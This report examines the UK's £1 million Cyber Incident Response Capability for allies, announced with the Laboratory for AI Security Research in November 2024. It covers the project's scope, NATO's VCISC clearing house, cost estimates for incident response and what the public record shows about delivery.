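# The UK's £1 million cyber incident response project for allies, announced with the Laboratory for AI Security Research

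## What was announced in November 2024, and whether it concerned AI

On 25 November 2024 the British government promised £1 million for a project to help other countries respond to cyberattacks. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Britain's foreign ministry, calls it the Cyber Incident Response Capability (CIRC). Ministers announced it in the same speech and press release as a new laboratory for research on the security of artificial intelligence (AI), under a headline about an "AI arms race". The project offered help to countries under cyberattack and was not specifically about AI. Neither the speech nor the press release limited the help to attacks that used AI.

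Pat McFadden made the announcement at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference at Lancaster House in London. NATO, the military alliance of European and North American states, had held the conference only once before. McFadden was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a historical title for a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. His brief included national security, as McKeon noted in *Russian threats will not 'dictate our decisions' on Ukraine, minister tells Nato* (2024).

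The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings together government departments, intelligence agencies, universities and the innovation firm Plexal. Its mission is to mitigate "risks to and from AI", according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. The government provided an initial £8.22 million, about eight times the budget of the cyber incident response project, and invited companies to contribute. The public money for both came from the Integrated Security Fund (ISF), a cross-government fund that the Cabinet Office oversees.

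### Two official descriptions

The Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office issued the press release jointly, as Markson reported in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024). Most of it is about the lab and the threat from Russia. Only one sentence describes the project, and it is identical in the copies published by Defence Online and the trade association ADS (*UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, 2024). It gives the project's purpose as "to share expertise so that allies can respond to cyber incidents more effectively".

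McFadden described the project differently in his speech. According to the government's published text, *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, the project is there to help countries with attacks on their critical national infrastructure. That term means the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, telecoms, transport and health services. Britain had recently added data centres to its own list.

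| | Press release | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get help | Allies | Countries, including NATO allies |
| What the help is for | Cyber incidents | Attacks on critical national infrastructure |
| What Britain offers | Shared expertise | Technical assistance |
| Who provides it | Not stated | Britain's public and private sectors |
| Budget | £1 million | Not stated |
| Any requirement that AI be involved | None | None |

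The two descriptions are compatible, but McFadden's is narrower. Sending engineers to help an ally restart a power grid is one way of sharing expertise, so everything he described fits within the press release. Taken alone, the press release would also cover much that he did not describe, such as a break-in at an ally's tourist board.

News reports differed depending on which text the reporter had used. Markson, who wrote before the speech, repeated the line about sharing expertise. McKeon, who reported on the speech, wrote of help with attacks on critical national infrastructure. The Foreign Office's explanation is closer to the speech. According to Martin, in *Incident response diplomacy*, the Foreign Office told the news site The Record that the £1 million would pay a private contractor to carry out incident response.

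### Warnings, training and emergency help

"Sharing expertise" could describe several ways that governments help each other with cyber security. Information sharing means passing on what one country knows about who is behind a threat, what malicious software they use and which weaknesses they look for. Capacity building is training, advice and equipment that improve a country's defences before an attack. Incident response means investigating a current or recent attack, removing the attacker and restoring the systems.

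In one British example of incident response, three London councils that share some services discovered an attack on 24 November 2025, and the security company NCC Group (2025) sent a team to work on site to contain the damage and restore services. An attack by a foreign state on critical infrastructure would probably require more. Martin expected such incidents to need extensive forensic analysis to work out what the intruders did and where they still have access, and thought they would be among the most expensive to handle.

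McFadden's wording fairly clearly points to incident response. He offered technical assistance on "combating those attacks", which implies that there is an attack to combat. A training course for an ally's officials in a year without attacks would be hard to describe that way. The press release's wording is broader. It could cover teaching a foreign team to run its own investigations, which would be capacity building but would also share expertise to help the team respond better. Thomson, writing for The Register, described a project that could warn allies about threats as well as deal with incidents as they occurred. Neither official text mentions warnings, though the press release's wording could cover an exchange of threat information.

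On balance, the evidence suggests the project was for incident response, because both texts call it an "incident response project" and the Foreign Office described paying for incident response when The Record asked about the budget. Some overlap with prevention is still likely, because British cyber aid has combined the two before. The Foreign Office's *UK boosts Ukraine's cyber defences with £6 million support package* (2022) describes support that also involved private industry, and that combined keeping Russian attackers out of vital networks with forensic help for the Ukrainian authorities.

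### Why it can look like an AI project

McFadden told the conference that the allies had to strengthen their defences in three ways. The first concerned new technologies. He said that adversaries were looking at how to use AI in war and that the United States had for the first time publicly named a state that used it in malicious cyber activity, so Britain would open the lab. He introduced the second, NATO's collective cyber security, with the words "In the meantime, the second thing we must do". He discussed the incident response project in this part, alongside sanctions and the public naming of attackers. The third concerned Britain's own digital defences, for which he wanted businesses to do more. He did not mention AI again after the first part.

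The press release made the incident response project look like a smaller part of the same AI programme as the lab. According to a written question in Parliament, the release was titled *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead in new AI arms race*. It opened with the lab and included only one sentence about the £1 million for incident response. TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the 'new AI arms race'*, Tech Monitor's *UK wants NATO allies to lead AI arms race* and Sky News' *UK in AI arms race with Russia as Putin 'wants destruction'* (2024) all described the project as help with cyberattacks or cyber incidents, but their headlines, like the release's, were about AI.

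eWeek blurred the two subjects further by reporting that Moscow had augmented its cyberattacks with AI. McFadden had not claimed that. He named only North Korea as having used AI for cyberattacks, saying it had tried to speed up its malware development and scan for security gaps, and he predicted that others would follow.

The people in charge of the lab treated it as separate from the incident response project. LASR (2024) announced its own launch that day, including its partners and £8.2 million in funding, but did not mention incident response. Stephen Doughty, the Foreign Office minister who also attended the conference, mentioned only the lab in his remarks for the press release. When the written question reached him a few days later, he replied in *Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024) that the programme to deliver the lab had "only just started its work". At that stage, a research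 programme had little to offer a country dealing with a cyber attack on its hospitals.

Later policy suggests the same conclusion. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, published in October 2026, the government explicitly described work on AI incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The government called this work new and expected it to require new expertise. These plans concern Britain's own preparations, so they cannot establish what it promised other countries in 2024. But if Britain had already been offering this kind of response abroad for two years, it would be odd for the government to call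 it new in 2026.

### Three invented cases

The scope is easier to see with examples. All three of these are made up.

If attackers use an AI model to write malware that shuts down an ally's power grid, the project covers the attack because of its target. How they wrote the code doesn't affect the ally's claim on British help, though it might well matter to the investigators. Such an attack is less far-fetched than it was when McFadden spoke. In November 2026, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

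The project covers attacks that involve no AI equally. For example, a criminal gang might get into an ally's hospital network with ordinary ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays. The project covers this under either official description, since hospitals are critical national infrastructure and a ransomware attack is a cyber incident. It covers attacks by criminals as well as soldiers because McFadden set no condition about who the attacker had to be.

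In the last case, someone tampers with an AI model that an ally's government uses to sort satellite images, so that it overlooks certain vehicles, but no essential service stops. This falls within the lab's remit. Its researchers were to explore vulnerabilities in AI tools, according to TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security Research*, and the aim in LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* is to keep AI technologies "robust, secure, and beneficial to society". The project does not clearly cover this case. McFadden's wording seems to exclude it unless the ally counts the system as critical infrastructure, though one could argue under the press release that tampering is a cyber incident like any other. If the same model were running part of the power grid and the tampering caused a blackout, the ally would have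 a claim under both McFadden's wording and the press release, for the same reason as in the first case.

### The Russian threat, and a dispute about it

McFadden's main reason for these measures was Russia. He described Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's electricity grid and airports, attacks on mobile networks that cut off communication for millions of people at a time, and attacks that sometimes disabled Kyiv's air raid warning system. He said that in the past year Russia's military and the criminals and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) on its side had widened their targets to NATO members and partners. Britain and its partners had recently exposed Unit 29155, a Russian military unit that had targeted government services, finance, transport, energy and healthcare in NATO countries. Groups aligned with the Russian state had claimed at least nine attacks on NATO states. He said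 Russia aimed to weaken the countries that support Ukraine and wear down their publics' willingness to continue that support.

He also named China, North Korea and Iran as sources of serious threats. But the examples he gave before introducing the incident response project were mostly Russian, and he did not attribute any of the Russian attacks to AI. They were attacks on power, phones, transport and health services, the kinds of targets one would expect a project for critical national infrastructure to cover.

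The speech drew most attention for McFadden's claim that Russia could use a cyberattack to "turn off the lights for millions of people". Several specialists objected in The Record's *UK minister criticized over 'hyperbolic' speech on Russia's cyber capabilities*. Kevin Riehle, a lecturer at Brunel University London and former US government counterintelligence analyst, called the speech "ridiculous". Three of the others work at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. James Sullivan, who directs its cyber research, complained of a "Hollywood scenario" that missed the real harm, which over the past decade had been "much more gradual and insidious". Jamie MacColl thought the claim was "not grounded in reality" and worried that a minister who spreads alarm helps Russian intelligence, which wants to create panic. Louise Marie Hurel made much the same point about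 the idea of Russia switching off a whole country with one click.

McFadden had spoken of millions of people and of power grids, not of a nationwide shutdown at one click. Still, his evidence did not fully support this claim. He could point to millions of Ukrainians who had lost their phone connections, and to attacks on the Ukrainian grid that he called crippling, but he gave no example of a cyberattack that had left millions without electricity. The Record printed no reply from the government.

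Sky News quoted a Mr Kines, who was more worried about power grids. He said there were "back doors" with no security whatsoever, and he wanted physical kill switches in the grid and fewer points of access from the internet. The exposure he described is a reason to take attacks on the grid seriously, but it does not show that Russia could black out millions of homes.

The critics objected to McFadden's language, and none of those quoted by The Record opposed the incident response project. The project's value does not depend on the blackout scenario, because responders are useful once an intruder is inside a network, whether the result is a city without power or a month of cancelled hospital appointments. Sullivan's argument does raise the question of how serious an attack should be before the UK helps. If most of the damage builds up slowly, through intrusions that never stop an essential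 service, then assistance reserved for attacks on critical national infrastructure will miss much of it. Allies would then do better under the press release's looser wording than under McFadden's.

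## Who could get help, and how it was meant to work

Martin's report for The Record gives the fullest public account of how countries could get help from the Foreign Office's private contractor. NATO members could ask for it through the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability (VCISC), an arrangement under which allies offer each other help after a serious cyberattack. Countries outside NATO were also eligible. The terms of the contract were not yet public in November 2024, and Martin did not report whether the £1 million covered one year or the whole project.

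The ISF supplied the money. According to the *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025), 2024–25 was the fund's first year, and the government created it by merging its overseas conflict work with domestic schemes such as the National Cyber Programme. CIRC had something in common with both because it was a cyber security project for other countries.

### Which countries count as allies

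The "allies" in the press release loosely covered NATO's other 31 members and an unspecified group of partner countries, because McFadden's wording was not limited to NATO and Martin reported that other countries were eligible.

Ministers did not name any of these partners when they announced the project. McFadden described attacks on two countries outside NATO, Ukraine and South Korea, without promising either of them help from CIRC. The announcement named no funder other than Britain.

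The press release listed foreign partners only for the lab. Markson reported that the lab would seek to work with like-minded countries, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This was an invitation to do research together, so it gave Australia and New Zealand, which are outside NATO, no special claim on British help with a cyberattack, though they could presumably ask for it like any other partner.

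### How a NATO member asks for help

At their Madrid summit on 29 June 2022, NATO's leaders decided to create what became VCISC. According to NATO's *Madrid Summit Declaration* (2022), members would build a "virtual rapid response cyber capability" voluntarily, using national resources. C4ISRNET's *NATO forging cyber response force amid growing Russian, Chinese threats* (2022) reports that the United States promised to contribute and that the allies were drawing on lessons from the war in Ukraine.

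NATO had the idea for VCISC before Iran's cyberattacks on Albania, though Martin correctly wrote that it launched VCISC in their wake. According to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack against Albania* (Watson, 2022), Iran attacked Albania on 15 July 2022. That was more than two weeks after the Madrid decision. The Record's *NATO allies' new cyber pledges to remain classified* traced the plan back further, to a NATO declaration in Brussels after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

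Albania gave the allies an early example of what such help involves. The cyberattack there disrupted critical government services, and Albania reportedly considered invoking Article 5 of NATO's treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Record reported that the US military sent about two dozen people to look for intruders in Albanian networks, and Watson said that American officials and private companies had worked on the ground for weeks. NATO's governing council condemned the attack on 8 September in its *Statement by the North Atlantic Council Concerning the Malicious Cyber Activities* (2022). According to NATO (2022), its experts and those of allies were already helping when senior NATO officials travelled to Tirana on 21 September to discuss further support.

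NATO announced the launch of VCISC a year later in its *Vilnius Summit Communiqué* (2023). Ministers had approved it the month before as a rapid, remote and voluntary response, according to the Spanish defence staff (EMAD) in *The Joint Cyberspace Command takes part in the first NATO Virtual Cyber* (2023). Christian-Marc Lifländer, who headed NATO's cyber and hybrid policy section, told The Record that VCISC was meant to help "a stricken ally" recover after an incident. He contrasted it with NATO's Cyber Defence Pledge, which covers what members should do beforehand.

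NATO calls VCISC a clearing house, meaning that it matches requests for help with offers. NATO has described the process in outline:

1. A member suffers a significant cyberattack and asks for support.
2. NATO puts it in touch with designated counterparts in other member countries.
3. Those countries decide whether to offer anything, since taking part is voluntary. They might analyse malware, share intelligence about the attackers or carry out digital forensics.
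4. NATO helps to coordinate the offers.
5. The countries that offered help provide it from their own national resources.

If a Baltic state asked for forensic help through VCISC, for example, British officials could offer Britain's contractor instead of taking government specialists off other work. The Foreign Office probably linked the two schemes because VCISC can be used to identify who needs help but relies on its members to supply the people, and CIRC would give Britain more people to supply.

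NATO members have rehearsed the arrangement several times. At the Vilnius summit, specialists from 11 countries, including Albania but not Britain, monitored a real network in use there, EMAD reported. In April 2025 Czechia ran an exercise for 20 allies on attacks against critical national infrastructure. Czech, Slovenian and Swedish experts helped design the simulated attack, according to GovConExec's *NATO Exercise Tests Coordinated Allied Cybersecurity Response*. VCISC first became part of a larger exercise in late 2025, according to Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*.

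### Gaps in the published procedure

It is unclear how serious an attack has to be to qualify for help. NATO's leaders set up VCISC for "significant malicious cyber activities", but they did not define "significant" when they announced the plan in Madrid or the launch in Vilnius. McFadden's condition, that the attack be on critical national infrastructure, specifies the target but not the amount of damage.

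The British side of the process is even less clear. Martin's account does not cover who in the government would approve a request, how quickly the contractor had to start or whether its staff would travel. Travel could be important because an engineer may need to be on site to repair a power station's damaged controls. VCISC offers remote help, whereas the Americans worked in Albania.

It is unclear whom a country outside NATO should ask for help. VCISC serves NATO members, so other countries would need another route, presumably through a British embassy or directly to the Foreign Office. Ministers did not describe one when they announced the project. A government that already works closely with British cyber officials would know whom to call, but others might have to find out during an attack.

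The British government has published rules of this kind for a similar domestic service. In 2025 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government hired Accenture to respond to cyberattacks on English councils. According to the contract notice (MHCLG, 2025), a council reports an attack to the NCSC, which grades its severity. The council qualifies for help if the grade is C3 or above, and the ministry can also approve help with less serious attacks. The ministry planned to appoint two companies that would take turns, and to send both if an attack hit many councils at once. Foreign governments may want more confidentiality than English councils, but the Foreign Office could publish a severity threshold and a contact point without revealing who had asked for help.

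### The precedent in Ukraine

Britain had already paid private companies to respond to cyberattacks abroad. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government started the Ukraine Cyber Programme with an initial £6.35 million. According to the Foreign Office, the programme helped Ukrainian government bodies respond to destructive attacks, including some that used Industroyer2, malware built to disrupt electricity supplies. It also supplied firewalls and protection against floods of traffic meant to knock websites offline.

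The government kept the programme secret until 1 November 2022 to protect its operations. The next year it announced an expansion worth up to £25 million over two years. The Defence Space reported that £16 million would come from Britain and that other countries might contribute £9 million.

The programme gave the Foreign Office experience of using private firms in this way, but it is only a partial guide to CIRC. The earlier programme served one country, began with more than six times as much money and combined emergency help with prevention. Companies that work in one country for months can learn how its networks are connected, whereas CIRC's contractor might have to start on an unfamiliar system while the attacker was still inside it, with instructions in a language none of its staff could read.

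Ukraine is outside NATO, so it could presumably have asked CIRC for help too. But in November 2024 it was still within the two years of expanded support, so it needed the new project less than a country with no British programme of its own.

### The European Union's reserve

The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve is closer to CIRC in design. It is a pool of trusted private companies that can help countries under cyberattack. The EU created it through the Cyber Solidarity Act, adopted in 2025. *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* (Alatalu, 2025) assesses the act for the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank.

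The EU reserve differs from CIRC mainly in who pays and who qualifies. Common EU funds support the reserve, while CIRC depended on one government's budget. EU member states can use the reserve, as can some non-EU countries in the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. Both schemes are for countries under attack, but the EU act is aimed particularly at large-scale incidents, while McFadden's offer was aimed particularly at attacks on critical national infrastructure.

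Moldova, for example, belongs to neither the EU nor NATO. It joined the Digital Europe Programme in 2024 and, by August 2025, had signed an amendment that would give it access to the reserve, Alatalu reported. Moldova could also ask Britain for help under CIRC, but it would have no published agreement to rely on. British ministers or officials would decide at the time whether to help.

On the other hand, the EU had a harder scheme to set up. In August 2025 Alatalu expected the act to take at least a few years to produce a working capability. Officials in several capitals told him they knew which of their companies they wanted in the scheme, but those companies had not yet shown interest. Some interviewees thought the EU's standard procedures might be too demanding for small firms. The Foreign Office needed only one contractor and did not have to agree terms with 27 governments, so it could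 in principle have started much sooner.

### What £1 million buys

The Foreign Office did not announce what it expected to pay for each response, but companies that sell to the British government publish their prices on an official online marketplace. One supplier's *Services Rate Card* (2024), from about six months before the announcement, lists £1,600 a day for incident response and forensics. At that rate, £1 million would pay for 625 days of one person's work.

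If an attack on an ally's hospitals kept eight responders busy for six five-day weeks, they would work 240 person-days at a cost of £384,000. The project could pay for two such responses, with £232,000 left to cover about 60% of a third. The table compares this example with a smaller job and a larger one. All three are invented, and their staffing is a guess.

| Job | Team | Person-days | Cost | How many £1 million covers |
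|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing malware remotely | 2 people for 1 week | 10 | £16,000 | 62 |
| Restoring a hospital network | 8 people for 6 weeks | 240 | £384,000 | 2, and most of a third |
| Removing a foreign state's hackers from a power grid | 12 people for 10 weeks | 600 | £960,000 | 1 |

Other published prices give similar results. CYFOR Secure's *Cyber Security Rate Card* (2024) lists hourly rates from £185 for an incident responder to £225 for the head of the team, or £1,480 to £1,800 for an eight-hour day. By January 2026 the first supplier had raised its daily rate to £1,750, according to its *Services Rate Card* (2026). At that price the £1 million would still cover two hospital responses, but less than 40% of a third response.

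The real cost of working abroad would probably be higher. The £1,600 rate covers office hours from Monday to Friday and includes travel only within the M25, the motorway around London. Responders to a serious attack often work nights and weekends, and some might have to fly to the affected country. However, the Foreign Office might have negotiated a discount. McFadden also said the public sector would take part, so the project might not have had to pay for government specialists' time.

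The budget would cover less work if the Foreign Office paid a retainer, which is an advance fee to have a company on call. Under NCC Group's *Retained Incident Response Services*, for example, the client pays a retainer fee and a separate fee for a number of hours of work. If the Foreign Office spent £200,000 on the retainer fee, the remaining £800,000 would buy 500 person-days, enough for two hospital responses with 20 days to spare. It would have spent the £200,000 even if no country asked for help. Without a retainer, the Foreign Office would pay only for work done, but it might struggle to find a company with free staff on the day of an attack. That risk is greatest when one attack hits many organisations, because they may all be calling the same few companies.

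How far the £1 million goes probably depends more on the difficulty of the attack than on the form of the contract. In the power grid example, one response uses up almost the whole budget, and McFadden had this kind of target in mind. The money would go much further on the smaller tasks that NATO members can request through VCISC, such as analysing malware. For comparison, MHCLG valued its contract for English councils at between £250,000 and £18.5 million, for a service that could run for up to five years.

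## What the public record shows about delivery

No public document found up to December 2026 identifies CIRC's contractor or any country that received help through it, mentions an evaluation of its work, or confirms that the Foreign Office signed a contract. The only page found that names the project is Martin's article from the time of the announcement.

The searches of web and news indexes covered the project's name, Foreign Office contracts on incident response and summaries of the ISF's cyber programmes. They did not include the search tools on the government's procurement sites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, or separate searches of Hansard (the record of Parliament), NATO statements and freedom of information releases. They could have missed a contract with an uninformative title.

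A project this small would leave little public record even if it went ahead. According to the *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025*, the ISF spent £124.57 million on cyber and technology that year, out of £965 million in all. CIRC's £1 million would be about 0.8% of the cyber and technology spending and 0.1% of the total. The annual report mentions neither CIRC nor the lab, LASR, which had a much larger budget and does exist, with a website listing its partners. So the omission is only weak evidence that CIRC never started.

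### The help for two Balkan allies

The closest thing to evidence of delivery is one sentence in the annual report, which the government published on 30 October 2025. In it, the government says the fund used British expertise to help "two Western Balkans NATO allies to counter and respond to malicious cyber-attacks".

The UK government did not name the two countries. Its *Foreign Secretary to put boosting security and tackling illegal migration* lists six countries as the Western Balkans: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. Only Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia are in NATO. If the annual report uses the same list, the fund helped two of those three.

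This was plausibly CIRC. The same fund paid, and as NATO members both countries could have asked for British help through VCISC. CIRC was meant to help countries "respond" to attacks, and the reference to British expertise resembles the press release's promise to share it. An official reporting CIRC's first results without revealing who had asked for help might have written much the same sentence.

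The timing makes this less likely. The financial year began on 1 April 2024, almost eight months before McFadden's speech, and the annual report doesn't date the help. Any help given in the summer of 2024 came before the project. If the help came through CIRC, the Foreign Office had about four months to hire a contractor and assist two governments, which is possible but quick. For one Balkan cyber contract the following spring, it took the Foreign Office 55 days just to get from the bid deadline to the start of work.

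The fund also had other ways to provide the help. It spent £40.06 million on the Western Balkans in 2024–25, separately from its cyber and technology budget. The UK government's *CSSF Programme Summary* describes an International Security Programme for the region, which was meant to counter threats from hostile states and build cyber resilience. The programme ran from April 2022 to March 2025. (The CSSF, or Conflict, Stability and Security Fund, was the ISF's predecessor for overseas work.) The ISF also supported cyber security institutions and legislation in Kosovo, Montenegro and North Macedonia. A Balkan government under attack might well have called the British specialists it already knew.

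On this evidence, the help more likely came from the existing Balkan work, which was under way all year, than from CIRC, which could have contributed for four months at most. If the help came before 25 November 2024, it almost certainly didn't come from CIRC, but if it came in early 2025, either could have been the source.

### Contracts worth about £1 million

In May 2025 the Foreign Office (FCDO) awarded two contracts for the Advanced Balkan Cyber Programme. These may be the CIRC contracts, because the ISF funded them and they total close to £1 million.

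BAE Applied Intelligence won the larger contract, worth £759,895 (FCDO, *ISF Cyber*, 2025). The smaller one went to Actica Consulting, but its price is unclear because the award notice (FCDO, 2025) gives £131,847 in the summary and £382,673 in the award details, and lists Actica twice. The two contracts therefore total either £891,742 or £1,142,568. Both run from 13 May 2025 to 31 March 2028. The notices describe the work only by the programme's title and a standard category for IT services.

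This programme's total budget is similar to CIRC's, but the two mostly differ in other ways. CIRC was open to all of NATO and to countries outside it, while this programme is for one region. The Foreign Office had spoken of one contractor for CIRC but hired two for this programme. The money also has to last almost three years, which leaves roughly £310,000 to £400,000 a year. A hospital response like the hypothetical one priced earlier, costing £384,000, would use most or all of a year's money. The budget therefore seems better suited to steady work, such as advice or training, than to emergencies.

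The price of about £1 million also doesn't distinguish the project from other Foreign Office cyber work. In 2023–24 another Foreign Office cyber programme spent £1.065 million on work by Shadowserver, an organisation that reports on internet threats, according to the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)*.

The Balkan contracts cannot account for the help described in the annual report either, because they began six weeks after that financial year ended. Nothing in the notices excludes BAE or Actica from helping a Balkan government during an attack, so they could still do so, but it would be under a programme with a different name and a narrower reach.

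Britain has paid for other cyber work in the region. In October 2025 it announced a £4 million project for cyber defence in the Western Balkans. The Government of Montenegro's *Balkan Cybersecurity Days* describes a 2025 conference with British support that included two days of technical training. Because Britain supports several cyber projects in the same few countries, a British cyber contract there is only weak evidence of work under CIRC.

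FCDO also hired BAE Systems Applied Intelligence for £300,000 from 13 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, but a connection to CIRC is not established. The contract's short term might suit an on-call service, though it would also suit many other kinds of work.

### What the government withholds

The ISF's programme summaries could answer most of these questions, because they list where a programme worked, its purpose, its budget and the organisations that carried it out. The government published summaries for Africa, covering 2024 to 2026, on 26 February 2026. It also published summaries for migration, covering 2024 to 2025 (UK government, 2026). No cyber and technology summary for those years was found.

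The government may have withheld details of the project. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund (ISF)* (2026), the index page for the summaries, says officials have excluded some programmes under freedom of information law because the work is sensitive. The government's *Integrated Security Fund* (2026), the page for the Africa programmes, gives national security and the safety of "beneficiaries, partners and partner governments" as the main reasons for withholding details.

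Both reasons could easily apply to CIRC. A government that has just removed intruders from its power grid may not want the intruders to learn how it found them, or voters to learn that it needed foreign help. For similar reasons, Britain kept its whole cyber programme in Ukraine secret for months.

These reasons explain the secrecy about the countries better than the secrecy about the contractor. The Foreign Office published the suppliers, prices and dates for the Advanced Balkan Cyber Programme, which is also ISF cyber work and covers a region where the government says it is countering hostile states. It could presumably have published the same details for CIRC without saying who had asked for help. It may have done so under a title that does not identify the project, or it may have added the work to an existing contract. The annual report also allows for arrangements other than a commercial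 contract, such as grants and delivery by government staff, although the Foreign Office had said it wanted a private contractor.

The summary may also just be late. The UK government (2025) published the predecessor fund's cyber summaries for 2022–23 on 30 January 2025, about 22 months after that year ended. With the same delay, the summaries for 2024–25 would appear in January 2027, so their absence in December 2026 does not prove that anyone has withheld them.

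Public reviews of earlier cyber work show how much detail is possible. The 2023–24 review covers the Global Cyber Programme, a Foreign Office-led programme that worked in Latin America, the Middle East and the Commonwealth, among other places. The reviewers scored the programme's outputs and rated progress towards its wider aims as amber. They were not satisfied with their understanding of the effect of the £1.065 million of Shadowserver work, so they recommended hiring an outside expert to check its quality. That work cost about as much as CIRC, so CIRC's small budget does not rule out a public evaluation.

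CIRC might have belonged to this programme, since one of the programme's aims was for partner governments to detect, report and respond to cyber threats effectively. It also had room for new projects if its budget grew as planned. The UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)* shows a planned budget of £17.3 million for 2024–25, compared with the £8.1 million the programme later spent in 2023–24. None of the documents found lists CIRC as part of the programme, but the latest of the reviews found ends eight months before the announcement. A review of the following year would be the obvious place to look for the project.

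### Money and ministers since the launch

The ISF allocated its funds one year at a time. If the £1 million was for 2024–25 alone, the project needed new money when the next financial year began, about four months after the announcement.

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, has since given Parliament the fund's budgets up to 2029, in one statement for 2025–26 (Jarvis, 2025) and another for the following three years (Jarvis, 2026). Neither statement mentions CIRC.

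| Financial year | ISF money for cyber and technology | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | £124.57 million | Spent |
| 2025–26 | £99 million | Allocated |
| 2026–27 | £118.5 million | Allocated |
| 2027–28 | £107.5 million | Allocated |
| 2028–29 | £100.5 million | Allocated |

The cut in 2025–26 may be smaller than the fifth it appears to be, because that figure comes from comparing an allocation with actual spending. Jarvis also left out of that year's table any activity that is exempt from publication, which could include CIRC.

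Later budgets suggest that cyber support for allies remained a priority. In February 2026 Jarvis named "strengthening the cyber and tech capabilities of the UK and our allies" as one of the fund's two largest areas of spending, along with countering Russian aggression. The two areas together receive 46% of the fund's budget for 2026–27. From that year, cross-government boards decide how to spend the money. Allocations also cover several years, which should make it easier to keep a contractor on call. Funding for 2027–28 and 2028–29 is less certain because the government is holding 20% of the allocations "at risk", meaning that it can move the money if priorities change.

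None of this is much evidence about CIRC in particular. Another £1 million would be about 1% of the cyber and technology budget in any of these years, so the fund could afford to continue the project in any of them but might still choose not to. The decision would depend on whether officials thought the first £1 million had been useful, and they have published nothing on that.

The project could also have continued after its ISF funding ended. The fund is partly for testing ideas that departments can then take over. In February 2026, Jarvis gave the example of Britain's ability to impose sanctions, which the fund had built up and departments would now pay for from their own budgets. If the Foreign Office had taken over CIRC in the same way, the project would no longer appear in the ISF's accounts.

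In January 2026 an MP asked what the Foreign Office was doing with international partners to improve the global response to cyberattacks and ransomware. Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, did not mention CIRC in his reply. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, he said that 42 international partners had supported British efforts to expose cyber threats, that 74 countries belonged to a British-led initiative against ransomware and that 27 had endorsed a code of practice on the trade in hacking tools.

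Doughty's silence about CIRC is slight evidence that it had not become a prominent success, though it could still have quietly helped someone. The question was so close to CIRC's purpose that he would have had good reason to mention it if British responders had restored an ally's hospitals. But ministers answer such questions in a few sentences and tend to choose large numbers. He also might not have been free to discuss such a case, since later in the same exchange he declined to discuss operational details of Britain's own cyber defences.

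The government has continued to make cyber agreements with allies. In October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham went to Berlin to launch a partnership against sabotage and cyberattacks, according to *UK and Germany launch joint-partnership to counter sabotage and cyber attacks* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

The most recent parliamentary answer found, UK Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2026), dates from later that month. The Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was holding states accountable for disruptive cyber operations against democratic institutions. Answering for the Foreign Office, Uma Kumaran listed cyber resilience, law enforcement, sanctions and diplomacy, but did not mention CIRC. Her omission is less surprising than Doughty's, because helping a victim recover does not in itself hold the attacker to account.
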